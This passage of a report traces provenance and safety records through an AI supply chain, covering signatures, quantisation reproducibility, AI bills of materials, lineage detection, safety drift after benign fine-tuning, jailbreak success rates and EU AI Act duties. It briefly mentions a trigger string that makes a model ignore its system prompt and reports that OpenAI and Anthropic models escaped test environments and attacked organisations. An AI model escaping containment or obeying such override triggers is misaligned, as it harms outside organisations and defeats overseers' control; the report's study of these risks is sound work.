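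Signature checking lags behind signing. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it, when a company selects it for an application and when a developer uses it in further training. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how operators deliver models to their servers, found that operators still have to enforce signature checks manually during delivery. Company C could therefore run a signed model for months without anyone checking its signature.

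CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. Companies begin by signing individual models, then link each model's signature to those of the models it was built from, and finally add structured claims that software can check against a policy. Signing released files, as NVIDIA and IBM do, is essentially the first level. The triage chain needs at least the second level, because the model that answers patients is two steps away from the one A trained.

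### Why a signature on the original does not cover the compressed copy

B's signature covers its 16-bit files, but C serves a 4-bit version with different hashes. C could sign its own file, which would show that the file came from C but not that C made it from B's model. To confirm that C did, someone would have to repeat the quantisation from B's files and get an identical file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked for the information needed to do this in the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None of the 198 repositories with usable files recorded enough. The original weights and any calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of them, but every repository lacked a record of how the publisher had built the quantisation software, including the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings.

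The computer and compiler settings used to quantise a model can change the result. Many quantisation methods divide the parameters into blocks and search for the scale that loses the least precision in each block. Some software builds calculate a × b + c with one rounding step and others with two. This tiny difference can lead the search to a different scale, which changes the stored numbers. When Liu and Tsai quantised one model on two kinds of computer with default settings, the results differed in three of four formats. A single compiler setting made the results match in all four, with no measurable loss of quality in the one configuration they tested.

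The result of 0 out of 198 reflects missing documentation and does not mean the files are impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, and the model cards gave enough information for only one. They reproduced seven exactly on one type of processor after taking the precision of each layer from the published file and choosing the right compiler setting. The quantiser uses calibration data to identify which parameters matter most. Recalculating this data from the same text gave slightly different values, and using them changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of parameters. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself.

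Accepting small differences could let an attacker's changes go unnoticed. Liu and Tsai's statistical test detected tampering spread evenly through a model once it was extensive enough, but missed a targeted edit.

Company C could close most of the gap by signing a manifest that lists the hashes of B's files, the calibration file and its own output, along with the recipe, software version and build settings. Anyone with the files could then repeat the step and compare the hash of the result with the one C signed. A match would show that C had copied B's model faithfully, including any fault that B or an attacker had planted in it.

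### What an AI bill of materials lists

When a product is built from many files, a reader needs to identify more than one of them. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in a system. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) distinguishes it from a model card, which mainly describes a model's behaviour and intended use.

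In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* with the European Commission. The document groups 50 fields into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Fields | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, when and with what tool; its version, format and signature; how components relate |
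| System | 9 | Name, producer, version and date; components; how data moves between them and how the system uses it; inputs and outputs; intended application |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, date and producer; hash; description, including limitations and lineage; architecture and training; inputs and outputs; licence; links to documents such as model cards |
| Datasets | 10 | Name, identifier and hash; content and origin; statistics; sensitivity, such as personal or medical data; links to other datasets and software; licence |
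| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protections such as filters and access controls; standards met; security contacts and policies; known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security measures, such as resistance to manipulation; operational measures, such as uptime and delay |

The working group says the fields are voluntary, although some countries may already require certain items by law. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI expects the guidance to change as the technology does. The working group considered a field for how much a system can decide on its own but left it out, partly because countries may cover this through safety rules.

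The clusters suit a security team better than a clinician. They have a place for the assistant's uptime but no dedicated place for how often it misses an urgent case, so that rate would have to go in a linked document. A bill of materials can therefore supply the identity and lineage parts of a safety record, but it can't replace the rest.

It also builds on a more general list, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency and partners in 13 other countries published on July 29. The document sets out 17 fields for any kind of software. Nine describe the SBOM itself, and eight describe each component: its producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, hash, hash method and dependencies. CISA adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 guidance. D would use the general fields for its web server and calendar tool as well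 as for the model.

The two documents define relationships between components differently, which affects whether a record shows a model's lineage. Under CISA's definition, one component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. B's medical model can run without A's original file, so A's model might not appear in the record. The G7 guidance adds a relationship for components "largely derived" from others, which is the link a reader needs to trace B's model to A's. CISA does usefully distinguish between information the author does not know and information the author is withholding.

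Neither document specifies how to encode the data. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats. Both are international standards that people and software can read, and both have begun to add fields for AI. Using either format does not guarantee that an entry is true. Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that both formats record lineage without any cryptographic check.

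### Tracing a flaw from Company A to the hospital

Here is a shortened bill of materials for the triage assistant, with hashes cut to four characters. D wrote and signed it in CycloneDX format on 20 November 2026. The entries are invented.

| Component | Producer and version | Hash | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | D, 2.3 | 71be | The product itself |
| Medical model, 4-bit | C, release of 3 October 2026 | Unknown to D; C's own list gives 9c41 | Assistant uses it through C's API |
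| Medical model, 16-bit | B, 1.2 | 5d07 | C's model derives from it |
| Base model | A, 1.0 | e83a | B's model derives from it |
| Medical training text | B, 50 million tokens | Withheld by B | B fine-tuned its model on it |
| System prompt | D, 14 | 0b62 | Included in assistant |
| Clinical guidelines | D, 1 November 2026 | c5f9 | Included in assistant |
| Calendar tool | D, 1.4 | 48ad | Included in assistant |
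| Answer filter | D, 3.1 | f216 | Included in assistant |

D has no access to the file for C's model, so it writes "unknown" for the hash, in line with both sets of guidance. D can still link to C's own bill of materials, where C is responsible for the entry.

Suppose Company A discovers in January that a certain string of characters makes its base model ignore the system prompt. It publishes an advisory with the model's name, version and hash. D's security software searches D's bills of materials, finds A's model in the one for assistant 2.3 and follows the links from A through B and C to the assistant. D's sales records show that the hospital runs version 2.3, so D can warn it the same day. If the hospital has its own copy of the bill of materials, it can search it without waiting for D.

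A search of the running files would have missed the problem because none of them has the hash e83a. If D had listed only C's model, the software would have reported no match, and D might have assumed the assistant was safe. CISA wants readers to be able to draw that conclusion when a component is absent from the list, but they can do so only if the list includes every earlier model in the chain.

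The list shows only that the assistant may have the flaw. B's fine-tuning may have removed it, or D's filter may block the string. D has to test the assistant and publish the result in its own advisory. CISA names two formats for this, VEX and CSAF. The G7 group warns that a bill of materials does little for security unless companies connect it to tools for finding and managing vulnerabilities.

### When the lineage is missing or false

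The search works only if B named A's model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models had a named base model. If the weights are public, an investigator can often identify an unnamed base model by working out which models are related and then which one came first.

A 2025 test by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena judges whether two models are related by checking whether their answers agree more than those of unrelated models would. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried it on 176 language models in *Witness Overlap*. The test found 146 of 160 true relationships and wrongly linked only one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing one base model with a million unrelated models on a large public site would produce about 400 false matches.

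Agreement between two models does not show which one is the parent. Li and colleagues work this out from the weights, using a third model from the same family. They treat each model's parameters as the coordinates of a point, so fine-tuning moves the point. Fine-tuning the same parent on different data usually moves it in unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to two of its children are roughly at a right angle. From one child, the directions to the parent and to the other child are more similar, because moving towards the other child also means moving partly back towards the parent.

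To compare models X and Y with a third model W, the method calculates the cosine of the angle at X between the directions to Y and W:

cos(X) = (Y − X) · (W − X) / (‖Y − X‖ ‖W − X‖)

It then calculates the cosine at Y in the same way and picks the model with the lower value as the parent. If two children have moved equally far from their parent in directions at right angles to each other, the cosine is 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at each child. In the real models, the averages were 0.02 at the parent and 0.55 at the children.

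This method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions across 16 families, compared with 74.4% for MoTHer, an earlier method. A variant found the original base model in all 16 families. Telling a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The method still worked when Li and colleagues rounded the weights to 8 bits, but they did not report a test at 4 bits like C's.

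These figures measure agreement with the lineage that developers had declared on Hugging Face, so any false declarations would distort them. To use the method, an investigator must already know the model family and have a third model from it, and the models' weights must be arranged in the same way. The method cannot identify all the models that went into a merge, and Li and colleagues did not show that it would still work after deliberate tampering. It could support a suspicion that B had used A's model, but a careful investigator would want other evidence before accusing B.

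Other methods put more emphasis on controlling errors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of possible source models, which should include all the true ones with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the stronger influence that examples from late in training have on a language model. If another model's behaviour, or text it has produced, correlates with the order of A's training data, the other model probably descends from A's. The test has a provable limit on false positives, but it requires the training order, which perhaps only A has.

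### When there is no file to check

Company D reaches the model only through C's API, so D has no model file to hash. C could publish a hash and a valid signature for one file and run another. D has to rely on the version label that C attaches to the service, and C may change the model without changing the label.

Sharif's draft states that no production system signs individual answers in a way that ties them to a particular model version. It proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to each answer, but it is one person's proposal, not a standard. Frequent updates also complicate ordinary bills of materials. CISA warns that issuing a new bill for every change to an online service could overwhelm both supplier and customer, and suggests that software could fetch snapshots through an API instead.

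D can get some evidence from the service's behaviour. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs detailed access to a source model but only text answers from the suspect model. Since B's model is public, D could use such a test to check whether C's service is related to it. But the test counts both identical models and modified descendants as related, so D could not use it to find out whether C had moved from B's version 1.2 to 1.3. It also assumes that the provider has not altered the service to evade it.

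For now, D's best entry would give C's exact version label, the dates of D's tests, and the hash that C reported, marked as C's statement. The hospital could then see that D had tested the service under that label, and that only C could confirm which file was running under it.

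## Does a safety record still hold after the model is modified?

Anyone can tell from a hash that Company C's file differs from Company A's, but not whether the difference would matter to a patient. A tested its base model for dangerous answers before B, C and D did their work. If A's results still held afterwards, D could copy them into its own record and save a lot of money.

A safety record mostly doesn't hold after the model is modified. In recent studies, ordinary fine-tuning for benign purposes made some models much less safe, left others about the same, and made a few safer. It is hard to tell which of these has happened from a description of the training data.

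### From general model to medical model

The closest evidence to the triage case comes from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,100 medical questions that a model should refuse or answer very cautiously. The questions cover ten categories, including covert poisoning, overdose and drug interactions. About 40% are disguised as professional requests, for example by claiming that the answer is for a toxicology report. An AI judge marked a response as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even partial or hedged. The unsafe-response rate is the percentage of questions that received such a response. On a sample of 200, the judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

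On a set of risky questions, Meta's general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time. The rate was 4.8% for one medical model derived from it and 61.2% for another, UltraMedical. UltraMedical also gave concrete, usable guidance on how to cause harm in 47.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the general model. Because every question was risky, these rates don't show how often UltraMedical would give dangerous answers to ordinary patients.

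A fair comparison also has to match each modified model with the version it was built from. Meta publishes a raw version of Llama-3.1-8B, without the later training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and its rate was 59.7%.

| Medical derivative | Parent, according to Li and colleagues | Parent's rate | Derivative's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 61.2% |
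| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (raw) | 59.7% | 23.9% |

Aloe-Beta is much safer than the model it came from, although it looks like another bad result when compared with the general model's 1.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to safety examples that Aloe-Beta's developers mixed into the medical training data. UltraMedical's result depends just as much on which model it started from. If its developers had started from the raw model, fine-tuning would have added only 1.5 points to the unsafe-response rate, rather than 59.6.

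The first two derivatives have the same listed parent and much the same purpose, but one is nearly 13 times as likely as the other to give an unsafe response. If B recorded only "fine-tuned on medical text", D could not tell which of these derivatives B's model resembled.

### Results across many derivatives

Averages over more models show a smaller but fairly consistent decline in safety. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and one fine-tuned derivative of each on 1,000 jailbreak prompts. The average share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer with no explicit refusal (the attack success rate) was 44.5% for the original models and 53.8% for the derivatives. These rates are far higher than most of those in the medical test, partly because the prompts were written to defeat safety training.

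Nine of the ten derivatives got worse. A version of Phi-4-mini fine-tuned for Chinese reasoning and science rose from 25.7% to 58.0%. The two medical derivatives rose from 54.2% to 64.7% and from 25.2% to 39.9%. The exception was Vikhr, a Russian-language version of Llama-3.2-1B, which fell from 40.5% to 32.1%.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and also found a Russian model that was safer than its parent, apparently the same one. The audit scored small models from two families on harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusals of harmless requests and general ability. The average safety score fell by 4.9 points out of 100 in the Llama family and rose by 0.7 in the Qwen family. The Llama figure includes a base model that nobody had trained to refuse. Without it, the average fall is 3.1 points. Of the 11 true derivatives, eight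 became less safe and three became safer.

Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand and included some that people had made unsafe on purpose, so these averages don't estimate how a typical downloaded model would behave. The individual results are more useful. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5 points on safety, while a model fine-tuned on harmful data lost only 2.7. Another Qwen derivative gained 18.5 points on safety, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7. A triage assistant that changed in this way might score very well on a safety test but refuse to discuss a patient's chest pain.

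### Harmless data, speech and other languages

Some of those public models had unknown or deliberately harmful training data. Two experiments used only harmless data, so the developers' intentions cannot explain the results.

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested three models that accept speech on 520 harmful spoken requests. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with between 0.2% and 7.7% of the requests. After fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmless recordings, they complied with between 2.9% and 32.7%, depending on the model and the amount of data. Compliance rose in eight of the nine results and fell in one. When the harmless recordings were selected to explore the worst case, one model's compliance rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. Roh and colleagues inspected the selected recordings and could not distinguish them from the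 random ones, so a developer who checked the data would not have noticed the risk.

The form of the data mattered too. One model's rate rose from 7.7% to 20.2% after training on a set of recordings, but fell to 2.1% after training on transcripts of the same recordings.

The damage can also appear in a language that the fine-tuning data did not include. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each resulting model on 291 harmful requests per language. A safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers and 17.9% of the fine-tuned models'. The English rate showed no detectable change. When they left Korean out of the fine-tuning data, the Korean rate still rose to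 about 18%.

A company that fine-tuned this model in English and retested it only in English would have found nothing wrong. Each training run took little more than an hour on a laptop, so a harmful change can fall far below a legal threshold based on computing power.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested compression. One method of storing the original model at 4 bits raised the share of flagged answers by 2.9 points, averaged over four languages, while another 4-bit method produced no detectable change. Each result comes from a single run on one small model, so neither is a good estimate for C's file, but together they suggest that a record needs more detail than "4-bit".

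### Why would harmless training weaken refusals?

The usual explanation is that refusal occupies a small part of the network and new training overwrites it. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory that safety training makes a low-rank change to the model's weights, like the BA term in LoRA. Later fine-tuning adjusts many of the same weights to make the new answers more likely. If the new examples contain no refusals, the training doesn't penalise the model for losing its tendency to refuse.

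Researchers look for this effect in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a request. They take the average activations for requests that the model refused and subtract the average for requests that it answered:

r = average(h for refused requests) − average(h for answered requests)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and r is called the refusal direction. For any new request, h · r / ‖r‖ measures the strength of the refusal signal.

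In two of the speech models, Roh and colleagues found that this signal became much weaker in the later layers after fine-tuning on recordings, and it was weakest in the versions that complied most often. Fine-tuning did not change the component that converts sound into activations, which was kept frozen. The researchers concluded that the models still recognised harmful requests but had stopped refusing them. Another result is consistent with this: a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought compliance close to zero on the same 520 requests. However, one of the two models had originally complied with only one of the 520 requests, so half of its refusal direction rests on a single example.

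Seth and colleagues call the low-rank theory contested, citing work that found the weight changes for safety and for ability are not linearly separable. If that is right, a developer cannot simply protect the "safety part" of the network and train the rest.

The other studies give mixed support. Nikkumbh and colleagues applied random changes as large as those made by fine-tuning, and the Korean rate did not rise, so the size of the change cannot be the whole cause. But they also found that the refusal signal had moved by about the same amount for English and Korean requests, even though only the Korean answers had become detectably less safe. Han and Takahashi found only a weak link between how far a model's refusal direction had turned and how much its overall score had fallen, and Sushi-Coder's refusal direction had hardly moved.

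Overwriting is probably part of the cause, since it explains why harmless data can do damage and why a reminder in the prompt can undo some of it. But it does not yet predict which model or language will be affected, so B would still need to run behavioural tests on its medical model even if it measured the refusal signal.

B could try to repair the damage. Behrouzi and colleagues retrained a small set of neurons in their ten derivatives and reduced the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed copies of the original model's refusals into the training data, which reduced the Korean rate to about 6% in the two runs they used for comparison. In those runs, the model also refused about 15% of harmless English requests that sounded dangerous, up from 9.6%. Because a repair also modifies the model, the repaired model needs the same tests as the fine-tuned one.

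### How much of the measured drift is real?

All of these figures come from automatic judges, and judges disagree. In the study by Behrouzi and colleagues, the ten original models had an average attack success rate of 44.5% according to the safety classifier Qwen3Guard and 17.0% according to another, Llama Guard 3. If A had used Qwen3Guard and B had used Llama Guard 3, their records could show an improvement of 27.5 percentage points in a model that had not changed.

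Even the same judge can score a model differently after fine-tuning. To check the rise in unsafe Korean answers, Nikkumbh and colleagues asked three native speakers from outside the team to read answers from the original model and one fine-tuned version, without telling them which was which. The classifier had found a rise of 14.1 points for that version, while the readers found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4. In a similar reading done earlier, one of the researchers found no statistically detectable rise.

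The classifier also flagged the models' Korean answers to harmless requests more often after fine-tuning, by 5.5 percentage points, so it may have been reacting partly to a new writing style. Safety probably declined, but by less than the headline figure.

Loss of ability can distort the results further. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Llama Guard 3 classified 27.0% of the original Qwen-3-4B model's answers as harmful. The share fell to 8.5% after training on school maths problems, so harmless fine-tuning can make a model safer, but it rose to 48.7% when the model was trained on multiple-choice science questions instead.

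That last figure is misleading. After being trained to answer A, B, C or D, the model often answered the unsafe requests with a single letter too, and the classifier counted many of those letters as harmful. Counting them as safe would also be wrong, because a model that can no longer write a sentence has not learned to refuse. That mistake may explain why the harmful rate dropped to 5.2% when the same model was trained on yes-or-no questions, although the researchers did not test this separately.

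Whether a modified model looks safer or less safe than the original can depend on the choice of test questions. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, substantially affected safety scores.

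For B, this means running A's original model and its own medical version side by side, with the same questions, judge and settings. B should include harmless questions and check that the answers make sense. People who speak the patients' languages should read a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Using A's published score as the "before" result would take less work, but any difference between the two scores might then come entirely from differences in how the models were tested.

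### Safe parts can make an unsafe assistant

Even if B does all this and its medical model passes, the assistant can still fail, because each component works on the output of the previous one. Neumann and Singh call for safety evaluations to consider such cascading effects, which they illustrate with a mental health chatbot.

The triage assistant could fail in the same way. A patient having a heart attack writes that he has bad indigestion. The search software correctly retrieves the guideline on indigestion, and the model follows it and rates the case as non-urgent. The filter looks for drug doses, finds none and lets the answer through. Each part has met its specification, so only a test of the whole system, from the patient's message to the urgency rating, could reveal the problem.

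That example is invented, but Li and colleagues tested real combinations by placing safety filters in front of several models. OpenAI's moderation classifier blocked 46% of their 1,100 risky questions. If it had also blocked 46% of the questions that a given model would answer unsafely, that model's unsafe-response rate would have fallen by the same proportion.

| Model | Without filter | Expected with filter | Measured with filter |
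|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 33.4% | 34.0% |

The filter helped the least safe model about as much as expected but didn't help the safest one, probably because the filter and the safer models caught the same obvious questions and missed the same subtle ones. Company D therefore cannot calculate the assistant's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its parts.

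A stronger filter, Llama Guard 3, reduced the unsafe-response rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.6% to 0.1%, but it also replaced the model's careful refusals with bare ones. As a result, the model's score for giving safe and useful guidance in reply to these questions fell from 96.2% to 1.3%. A bare refusal could itself be dangerous, because someone who asks about an overdose may need to hear where to get help. The filter also blocked roughly 7% of harmless clinical questions.

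There is less evidence about document stores and tools. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An, Zhang and Dredze as evidence that retrieval can change a model's safety, but their own experiments did not include retrieval. The medical benchmark did not cover assistants with retrieval or tools either. For a product like D's, the most relevant evidence will usually be D's own test of the whole assistant.

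### What survives each change to the triage assistant

Facts about the model's past, such as what A trained it on, remain true whatever C does to the file. A's test results also remain true of A's own model, but results about behaviour may not hold for C's modified version. In the table below, a statement "needs retesting" if it may still be true but nobody should rely on it until someone has repeated the test. It "lapses" if it has become false or describes something no longer in use.

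No study has tested this invented assistant, so every row is an inference from general evidence. The last column lists any measured evidence behind each row.

| Change | Survives | Needs retesting | Lapses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fine-tunes A's model | A's account of its training; A's results for A's own file | Unsafe answers, medical accuracy and refusals of harmless questions, in every language patients use | A's hash as the identity of the model; any claim that A's results describe B's version | **Measured:** fine-tuning changed safety by very different amounts in different models |
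| C quantises B's model | A's and B's accounts of their training | The same behaviour, plus missed urgent cases | B's hash as the identity of the running file | **Measured:** one 4-bit method raised flagged answers slightly and another did not, on one small model. **Inference:** any effect on missed urgent cases |
| D rewrites the system prompt | The records for the model file | The 400-case test; refusals | The old prompt version; any description of intended behaviour that the new prompt contradicts | **Measured:** a safety prompt sharply reduced harmful compliance in three speech models. **Inference:** smaller changes in wording can matter too |
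| D updates the guidelines | The records for the model file | The 400-case test, starting with cases that the new guidelines affect | The old guideline date | **Mostly inference:** earlier research found that retrieval can change safety |
| D replaces the filter | The records for the model file | Missed urgent cases, unsafe answers and blocked harmless questions, all with the new filter on | The old filter's version and test results | **Measured:** a filter's own detection rate did not predict how well it worked with a given model |
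| D lets the calendar tool make bookings | The records for the model file | The whole path from a patient's message to a booking | "Read-only"; any argument that the tool is safe because it cannot act | **Inference** |
| The hospital accepts patients who write in Korean | The English results, for patients who write in English | The whole assistant in Korean, with Korean speakers reading a sample | The restriction to English | **Measured:** after fine-tuning, one model became less safe in Korean with no detectable change in English |
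| The hospital stops using a nurse to confirm ratings | The 12 missed cases in 400, as a fact about the software, since D ran that test without a nurse | What happens to patients when staff act on unconfirmed ratings | The nurse as a safeguard; D's reasons for accepting the risk | **Inference** |

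## Who does the law require to write these records?

Retesting a modified model costs money, so a company may skip it unless a customer or a law requires it. If the hospital is in the EU, the law requires Company A to document its model and will require Company D to document the finished assistant. Companies B and C have almost no duty to document anything, although their changes would be the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct. In the United States, the California and New York laws on AI safety apply to none of the five organisations.

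### What Company A owes as a model provider

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Under the model rules, the provider is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. For example, the rules don't cover a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

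Company A's model is well inside them. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

which is about seven times the threshold. If A uploaded the model to a public site, A would be the provider, and the site's owner would not.

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives providers four duties. A provider has to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the authorities on request. It has to give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties, although it may protect trade secrets. It also has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

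The first two duties should produce most of what D needs from A. But a provider could complete the Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form without reporting any safety test results, even though Article 53 names evaluation results.

### Models with systemic risk

More duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the law presumes pose systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

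The European Commission summarises these providers' duties under Article 55 in its published answers to questions about the guidelines. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, which includes documenting adversarial tests, where testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse. Providers that follow the Code of Practice set out much of this in a Model Report.

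Company A's model is far below that level, so Article 55 doesn't apply unless the Commission designates the model. The threshold makes sense for risks such as help with biological weapons, which the most capable models are most likely to pose. But a small model can also miss a heart attack, so the threshold has little to do with the risk in the hospital. The Act deals with that risk through its rules for systems.

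### The open-source exemption

Company A might escape its first two duties under Article 53. Providers don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or information for downstream companies if they meet these conditions:

- the licence is free and open-source, and lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model
- the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public
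- the provider does not monetise the model
- the model does not pose systemic risk.

A provider from outside the EU that meets the exemption's conditions also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. Publishing the weights alone is not enough. If A's licence barred companies from distributing modified versions, A would lose the exemption and owe the full documentation.

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and innovation, and a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already been highly transparent. The second reason is weak for safety. The Commission accepts that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so it still requires exempt providers to publish a training summary and have a copyright policy. An open release may also reveal little about test results, since nobody can work out from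 A's weights which medical questions A tested or how many the model got wrong.

One argument for the exemption is that D can at least test an open model itself, though D would have to pay for tests that A may already have run.

### Deadlines and fines

The duties take effect at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August. The EU said it postponed them mainly because the technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the rules depend on.

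| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI that is high-risk because of EU product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices |
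| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

A's duties therefore already apply unless it released its model before August 2025, while D's duties under the AI Act do not begin for at least a year.

The Commission's AI Office supervises model providers. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of models, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

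### The first investigations

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, but it may soon open its first formal cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

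On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered that report two days later. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point there was no formal case against either company and no finding of breach.

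Part of the dispute seems to be about records. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of Euronews reporting, states that the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

It is also unclear whether the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a developer might have no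 legal duty to document what a model does before release, even if it harms outsiders during a test.

### Company B and the one-third rule

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The AI Act does not specify when this happens. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

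Company B fine-tuned A's 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's training | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 8 billion | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Company B's fine-tuning | 8 billion | 50 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

B would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to become a provider. The number of parameters is the same in every row, so it cancels out and the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. The Commission wanted this result because a fixed threshold would have treated people who modify large models more strictly than people who use the same data to modify small ones.

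If B did not know how much computation A had used and could not estimate it, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². That is lower than the normal threshold for A's model, so not knowing would not help B, but B's fine-tuning would still fall short of the threshold by a factor of about 14,000.

C's position is similar, because quantisation needs little or no further training and so uses almost none of the computation that the test counts.

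A modifier that crossed the threshold would usually have to document only its own changes. If the model were one with systemic risk, however, the modifier would have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. They also leave some cases open. For example, if B had fine-tuned the model through an online service run by A, A might count as the modifier, because control of the weights is an important factor. Still, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It accepts that few modifications may meet the test today.

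The test has little connection with safety. The short laptop runs that made one model's Korean answers less safe would not have made anyone a provider. Even the principle behind the threshold might not cover such cases, because a model that refuses less often is not clearly more general or more capable.

A must document the model it trained, but B has no duty to document the changes it made to that model. As a result, the model rules don't require any company to describe B's medical model, which is the version D is using.

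### What Company D owes for the finished assistant

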